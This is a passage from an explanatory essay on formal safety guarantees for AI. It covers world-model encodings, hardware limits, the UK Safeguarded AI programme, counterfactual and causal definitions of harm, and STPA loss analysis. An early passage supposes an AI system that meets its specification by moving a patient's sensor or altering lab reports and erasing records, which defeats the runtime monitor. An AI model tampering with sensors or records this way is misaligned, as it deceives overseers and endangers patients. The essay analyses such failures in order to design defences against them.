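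The consequence for a specification written over observations doesn't depend on that estimate. Suppose a hospital's AI system manages a patient's oxygen supply, and its specification requires a normal reading from the sensor on the patient's finger.

| Situation | Oxygen in the blood | Reading | Judged by readings | Judged by states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment works | normal | normal | acceptable | acceptable |
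| Treatment fails | low | low | bad | bad |
| Treatment fails and the sensor is on a nurse's finger | low | normal | acceptable | bad |

If the encoding α depends only on readings, it maps the first and third situations to the same model state. Labeling that state bad makes the proof fail whenever treatment works, and labeling it acceptable violates harm coverage. The runtime monitor would also miss the third situation, because the reading matches what the model predicts for a healthy patient.

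Dalrymple and colleagues' definition keeps states and observations separate, so a specification can refer to quantities that no sensor measures directly, such as oxygen in the blood. This is the right form for the specification, but it works only if the variable named "blood oxygen" in the world model tracks the oxygen in the patient's blood. Engineers who build the model from physiology can give reasons to think it does. In a black-box simulator trained on sensor readings, the variable may track the readings instead, and more readings of the same kind won't reveal the difference.

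One remedy is to make tampering harder than doing the intended task, by installing redundant sensors and having people try to defeat them. A blood sample sent to a laboratory would expose the misplaced sensor, unless the AI system could also alter the laboratory's report. ARC considers this approach plausible but fragile. An AI system that took control of the data center could erase the sensors' records, and it would be alarming to depend on defenders always having the physical advantage.

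### Limits built into hardware

Another response is to restrict what a machine can physically do, so that safety depends less on its software or on anyone's definition of harm. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, proposes hardware that limits a robot's speed, force and reach whatever state its software is in, much as a circuit breaker trips when the current is too high. Young presents the proposal as ongoing conceptual work, not a tested design.

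Part of Young's case is a theorem that no specification of harm can be complete. Let O be the truth about whether something is harmful and I the AI system's specification. If O is uncertain, the theorem says that the information I carries about O is always less than the total information in O:

I(O; I) < H(O)

Uncertainty alone doesn't make the inequality strict. If O is a coin toss and I is an exact record of the result, the two sides are equal. The inequality is strict only if the specification leaves some of the truth undetermined, and Young assumes this is the case for external concepts such as harm. The assumption is plausible, but a specification with incomplete information about harm can still forbid every harmful action if it also forbids many harmless ones.

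Physical limits make the simulation condition easier to meet because the proof needs a model of the limiter, not of the AI system. Like the infusion pump that stops by itself after 10 mg, these limits give no reason to trust the AI system. The hardware still needs checking because, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips they ran on.

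How much harm a limit prevents depends on how closely the limited quantity matches the harm. A household circuit breaker typically trips at 15 amperes or more, which protects the wiring from fire, but a tenth of an ampere through the heart can kill. A robot arm too weak to break a bone can still hand a patient the wrong tablet. For an agent that sends emails, limits on force and speed would prevent almost no important harms, but cutting its network connection would prevent many.

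### What the UK programme has built

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. Its original aims were to show that frontier AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

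Both aims have changed. Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had stopped a competition to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because frontier models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI* reports that the agency then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications but let the first-round projects finish. Ammann took over as director and wrote in the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, and that the £18 million meant for machine learning would go to tools.

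The toolkit is meant to let many AI agents write formal models, specifications and proofs together, and let people audit the results. Its parts include a common mathematical language for systems that mix software, physical processes, chance and nondeterminism, a database that accepts a theorem only with a valid proof, and interfaces that show hidden assumptions and counterexamples. In 2026 ARIA still described the toolkit as under construction. The most concrete application on its page is a project on drug supply chains. The project team interviewed more than 80 professionals, built a library and mathematical models of supply chain processes, and was working with companies to test AI tools. These are useful foundations, but they do not yet include an AI system with a certificate about outcomes in the world.

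The programme's first priority is now cybersecurity. By December 2026, ARIA was inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, under clearly stated assumptions about what attackers can do. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner tries to break what they build. Ammann cites as precedent an earlier American military research programme in which verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people aboard.

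The simulation condition is also easiest to meet for software, because programmers have already written down most of the rules. The proofs still rule out only the harms covered by the properties that the teams choose. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure. Such a firewall could provably block every unauthorized connection and still pass on a dangerous command from someone who had stolen an operator's password.

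Ammann still wants the toolkit to handle claims about outcomes, such as an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with if the system had done nothing. She also lists three concerns beyond the technical work: how the people affected should decide which risks are acceptable, how the recipient of a proof can know it describes the system in front of them, and how institutions can keep the technology accountable once it is in use.

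## Formal definitions of harm

Ammann's bound on harmful outcomes "compared with if the system had done nothing" contains a definition of harm. Harm coverage instead assumes that some real states are harmful and concerns only whether the model labels them bad. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define harm precisely enough for software to use the definition. The philosopher Ben Bradley thought this hopeless, calling harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" that should be replaced by better-behaved notions. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) recounts his view before offering its own definition.

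### Better off otherwise

On the most widely accepted definition, the counterfactual comparative account, an act harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula. Suppose an agent takes action a in circumstances x, and the outcome is y. Let ā be a default action to compare it with, and let U be the person's utility, a number for how well off she is. The harm is then

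h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

The sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action could have led to, each weighted by its probability given what actually happened. Because of the maximum with 0, only outcomes in which she would have been better off count.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. In the model, a patient's chance of recovering untreated is unrelated to how they respond to either treatment. Survival has utility 1, death has utility 0, and the default is no treatment.

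| Out of 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80 | 80 |
| Survive but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die but would have survived untreated | 0 | 10 |
| Die and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |

The expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, which equals the gain in survival over no treatment. Richens and colleagues proved that this equality holds in general, so an agent that maximizes expected utility is indifferent between the two treatments. An agent can avoid harm by maximizing U − λh instead, where λ sets the extra weight on harm. They tested this on a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. With λ = 100, the best dose fell from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. Accepting a 2% smaller effect on symptoms could reduce the expected harm by 90%.

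On this account, an outcome alone doesn't show whether an act was harmful. Two patients who die after treatment 2 may be identical on every measurement, though the treatment harmed only the one who would have recovered without it. A safety model that labels every death bad includes both patients, along with deaths that no treatment could have prevented. To label only the harmed patient, the model's state must record whether she would have recovered untreated, which nobody can observe once she has had the treatment.

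Clinical trials don't determine the number of patients harmed either. The survival rates for treatment 2 are compatible with anything from 0 to 20 harmed patients in 100, depending on how many of the allergic patients would have recovered untreated. The same range applies to treatment 1, whose harm is zero only because the model assumes it never makes anyone worse. A proof that a system causes little counterfactual harm therefore relies on a causal model that can only be partly tested by experiment.

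### When something else would have done the same damage

The counterfactual account has trouble with preemption, where one cause does damage that another would otherwise have done. In Bradley's example, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so he would have been no better off. On the simple counterfactual account, then, the heart attack did not harm him.

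The hospital's medication assistant could escape blame in the same way. Suppose it orders a second 8 mg dose at 14:00, and the overdose injures the patient. If it hadn't, a doctor would have made the same mistake. Let A be 1 if the assistant orders the dose, D be 1 if the doctor orders it, and I be 1 if the patient suffers an injury:

D = 1 − A
I = max(A, D)

In fact A = 1, D = 0 and I = 1. If A had been 0, D would have been 1 and I would still have been 1, so the assistant harmed nobody. By this reasoning, if two copies of a faulty assistant were each ready to take over from the other, neither would count as harming anyone.

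Richens and colleagues handle such cases by restricting the comparison to certain causal paths. The assistant's order affects the injury directly and through the doctor's behavior. If the analyst holds D at its actual value of 0 and changes A to 0, the patient avoids the injury. The assistant's direct harm is therefore 1, while its total harm, which includes the effect on the doctor, is 0. Richens and colleagues treat these values as correct answers to different questions.

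Beckers and colleagues instead build a theory of causation into the definition. An event harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- H1: the person's utility is below a default utility d.
- H2: the event, rather than some alternative, caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.

To test for causation, the analyst may hold any other variables at their actual values. Holding D at 0 again shows that the assistant's order caused the injury. If the default is an uninjured patient, the assistant harmed the patient. The harm is strict if it also meets a third condition, H3, that the alternative would not in fact have led to a worse outcome. The alternative would have led to the same injury, so this harm is strict.

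### Default actions and default utilities

Both definitions classify the overdose the same way but use different baselines. Richens and colleagues compare what happened with the result of a default action, while Beckers and colleagues compare it with a default level of well-being.

Both definitions need a default to separate harming someone from failing to benefit them. If Batman keeps a set of golf clubs that he considered giving to Robin, Robin is worse off than he might have been, but few people would say that Batman harmed him. Both definitions give this result if the default is that Robin gets no clubs. But if Batman has bought Robin clubs at the start of every season, the default might be that Robin gets them, in which case Batman harms him by keeping them.

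In other cases, the definitions can give different verdicts.

| Case | Richens and colleagues | Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A patient dies after treatment 1, and treatment 2 would have saved her | No harm if the default is no treatment | Harm if the default is survival |
| A doctor follows the guidelines, and the drug causes a rare and severe allergic reaction | No harm if the default is to follow the guidelines, harm if it is no treatment | Harm if the default is the patient's health before the drug |
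| An officer leaves a soldier to drown, and a sniper shoots the soldier. Another sniper would have shot him during a rescue | No harm by the officer | Harm by the officer if the default is survival |

Beckers and colleagues use the case of the guidelines to object that a default action can never be harmful under the definition of Richens and colleagues. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is harmless only compared with itself, and that an analyst can choose "no treatment" as the default. They use the case of the drowning soldier to object to the definition of Beckers and colleagues. If the analyst holds fixed that the other sniper did not fire, a rescue would have saved the soldier, although no rescue could really have succeeded. But Beckers and colleagues point out that the remedy Richens and colleagues propose, choosing which paths to count, also lets the analyst tailor the verdict.

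Beckers and colleagues regard the adjustable default as an advantage because people who disagree about whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain can express this as a disagreement about the default. An adjustable default suits a courtroom, where each side can challenge the other's choice. In a safety proof, however, the developer may choose the default alone, and some choices make the result vacuous. Utilities in their definition run from 0 to 1, so if the default d is 0, nobody's utility can fall below it and every system provably harms nobody. If a definition uses a default action instead, a developer can get the same result by choosing whatever the system already does.

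### Adding and removing variables

The verdict on the overdose also depends on whether the model includes the doctor. Suppose an engineer omits D and keeps only A and I. The correct equation is then I = 1, because the patient is injured whether or not the assistant orders the dose. Changing A makes no difference, and there is no other variable to hold fixed, so under either definition the assistant harmed nobody. An experiment wouldn't reveal the omission, because the patient would still be injured if the assistant were stopped, as the smaller model predicts.

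*Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) examines how judgments about causation depend on the choice of model. In one example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Which throws count as causes depends on how the model represents the hits.

| Variables besides the two throws and the bottle | Causes of the bottle shattering |
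|---|---|
| None | Both throws |
| Whether Suzy's rock hits, and whether Billy's rock hits | Suzy's throw only |
| One variable for whose rock hits | Not Suzy's throw |

With the merged variable, Suzy's throw no longer counts as a cause, because the model can't represent a situation in which neither rock hits. Halpern and Hitchcock write that "Nature does not provide a uniquely correct set of variables", but they offer rules for choosing. For example, the values of a single variable should exclude each other, which rules out the merged variable because both rocks could hit. They also advise including a variable that distinguishes the actual cause from its rival. In the hospital example, the engineer can follow that advice only if they already know that the doctor was about to order the dose.

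*Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (Halpern, 2014) shows that the verdict need not settle as the model becomes more detailed. Even if each new variable preserves all the relations among the old ones, an event can alternate between being a cause and not being one infinitely often as variables are added. Under suitable assumptions about which situations are normal, a new variable can turn a cause into a non-cause but can't turn it back. This result applies to an older definition of causation, which lets the analyst set other variables to values they never had, but under the definition that Beckers and colleagues use, adding the doctor turns "no harm" into "harm".

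The list of available actions matters as much as the list of variables. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds. Its design allows the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to react to an alert, so it steers into a safety fence without alerting him, injuring him. Let his utility be 0 for hitting the other car, 0.5 for hitting the fence and 1 for no injury. The manufacturer's model contains only two actions, doing nothing and hitting the fence. In this model, the car harms Bob but does not strictly harm him, because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob says he would have avoided both collisions if the car had alerted him. If he is right, adding "alert the driver" as a third action makes the harm strict.

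The formula from Richens and colleagues is also sensitive to the choice of default. The total harm is max{0, 0 − 0.5} = 0 if the default is to do nothing, and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 if the default is to alert Bob. A precise definition of "bad" therefore doesn't remove the encoding problem, because someone still has to choose the variables, actions and defaults it uses.

### Moving baselines

Recent work has extended these definitions to AI agents and to choices among several actions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines harm relative to an AI agent's internal model of the world. This definition suits the question of whether an agent would choose an action it expects to be harmful. But an agent whose internal model leaves out allergies could expect no harm from a dose that kills an allergic patient.

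*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares an action with an alternative that performs worse on average. The harm rate is the share of individuals who would still have done better with the alternative, and the harm value measures how much they lose. Separating the two matters because an action can harm many people slightly or a few people severely.

In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) found a problem with counting harmed people when there are more than two options. They imagine three ways to manage latent tuberculosis, with six possible outcomes ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

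| Option | Outcomes, with rank | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop tuberculosis resistant to weak antibiotics (3), 1/6 recover without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

Strong antibiotics benefit at least half the patients compared with no treatment, and weak antibiotics benefit at least half compared with strong ones. A hospital that switches whenever a new treatment helps at least as many patients as it harms would therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones. But at least two-thirds of its patients would have been better off with no treatment than with weak antibiotics.

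Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing average utilities, which can't produce such a cycle. Here the averages are equal. The cycle arises because the hospital ignores the size of each gain or loss and changes its baseline after every switch. The formula from Richens and colleagues weighs each loss by its size. With one fixed default, it gives each treatment a single expected harm, so ranking treatments by expected harm can't produce a cycle either. In practice, baselines move as new treatments become standard care. AI developers could face the same problem if they compare each new version only with the one before. Every update could help at least as many people as it harms, and the last version could still be worse for most people than the first.

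### Can an incomplete specification cover every harm?

*What is Harm?* (2025), published earlier the same year, is the source of the inequality behind Young's proposal for physical limits. It states that the information a specification carries about harm, I(O; I), is always less than the total, H(O), so no specification of harm can be complete. An exact record would make the two equal, and Young writes ≤ in one passage. To make the inequality strict, the proof assumes that harm is external to the specification and therefore contains information the specification lacks, which is what the theorem is meant to prove. If "external" means only that people outside the system decide what counts as harm, the strict inequality doesn't follow. For example, a hospital could define harm by a short official list, and an engineer could copy the list exactly. The assumption is more plausible for harm in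 general, since people disagree about it and keep discovering new kinds.

Even if the strict inequality holds, it doesn't show that a specification must allow some harm. Suppose 10 of 100 equally likely orders are harmful. Young proposes the ratio I(O; I)/H(O) as a measure of safety and says that a lower ratio means a more dangerous system.

| What the specification forbids | Harmful orders it allows | Ratio |
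|---|---|---|
| All 10 harmful orders and 40 harmless ones | 0 | 23% |
| 9 harmful orders and no harmless ones | 1 | 83% |
| All 90 harmless orders and no harmful ones | 10 | 100% |

The first specification is very incomplete in Young's sense, because an order it forbids has only a one-in-five chance of being harmful, but it still satisfies harm coverage. The third gets a perfect score because reversing its labels would identify exactly the harmful orders, yet a system that follows it does the most damage. The ratio does not distinguish missed harms from false alarms, while a safety proof needs to rule out only missed harms.

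A cautious specification covers all harm only under two conditions. First, people must know enough to draw a boundary around every harmful action, even if they can't classify each action inside it. When they disagree about what is harmful, they can forbid whatever any of them objects to, but this misses any harm that none of them has thought of. Second, at least one permitted action must be harmless. Young's example of medical triage violates the second condition because a hospital can treat either one patient with severe injuries or five with moderate injuries. Someone goes without care whatever the system does, and refusing to act is worse.

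### Starting from losses

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, analysts choose the variables late. As she and John Thomas describe it in the *STPA Handbook* (2018), stakeholders first list the losses they consider unacceptable, such as death, injury or the exposure of private information. Analysts then identify hazards, which are system states that will lead to a loss under some set of worst-case conditions. Next they map who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller receives. For every control action, they ask whether it could create a hazard if the controller takes it, fails to take it, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it too long or stops it too soon. Finally, they look for what could cause these unsafe control actions.

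For a formal proof, engineers can then choose the variables needed to express these hazards and actions. For the medication assistant, the analysis could begin like this:

| Loss | Hazard | Unsafe control action | Variables the model needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overdose injures a patient | The patient has more than 10 mg within 24 hours | The assistant orders a dose that takes the total over the limit | Every dose received, from any source and before admission |
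| An allergic reaction kills a patient | A patient receives a drug to which they are allergic | The assistant orders that drug | The patient's identity and allergies |
| A patient's illness gets worse | The patient goes without a drug they need | The assistant refuses or delays a necessary order | The patient's need for the drug and the time of the last dose |

An engineer who starts from the ordering software's records has variables for the size and time of an order, but nothing in those records suggests adding one for allergies. Starting from deaths and injuries gives the engineer a reason to ask what else could cause them. The third row also rules out making the system "safe" by having it refuse every order.

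This approach avoids the problem of preemption. An overdose is a loss whether or not a doctor would have ordered the same dose, so the hospital has to prevent both mistakes. It can leave the people who assign liability to decide who harmed the patient. But comparing an outcome with what would otherwise have happened is still useful when some losses are unavoidable. If the best treatment for a disease saves 80% of patients, no hospital can prove that nobody will die of it, and a doctor choosing between two such treatments has good reason to ask which deaths each treatment itself causes.

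Leveson treats safety as a property of the whole system, since hazards often arise from interactions between parts that each work as designed. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly argue that whether an AI model is safe depends largely on where and how people use it. For instance, a request for a persuasive email may not include whether the email is for marketing or phishing. They therefore argue that many defenses belong outside the model, such as in email filters. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) likewise argue that an AI system's effects depend on its permissions, its users and the safeguards around it, as well as on its abilities. They start with catastrophic outcomes and ask which failures would have to occur along the way.

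The same medication assistant can be safe in a hospital where every prescription goes through one record and dangerous in one where doctors also prescribe on paper. A proof that a network never orders more than 10 mg at once can still be one step in an argument about the hospital, just as a bound on a network's output was one step in the proof about the car in a crosswind. But presenting such a proof as the whole argument is misleading.

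A method that starts from losses can cover only the losses people foresee, but people can often foresee a loss without foreseeing its cause. At Thule, people could have listed "we attack a country that has not attacked us" as a loss and "the station reports an attack when there is none" as a hazard without thinking of the moon. An engineer working from that hazard would have had a reason to allow for radar echoes from any source.

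But some losses are themselves unexpected. Young gives the example of algorithmic bias that people discover only years after deployment. The list of losses also depends on who helps to write it. Hospital managers might leave out the distress of a patient who learns that a machine refused her medicine, while the patient would probably put it near the top. The hospital can invite more people to contribute and can update the list after every incident, but a proof written before an update doesn't cover the losses it adds.
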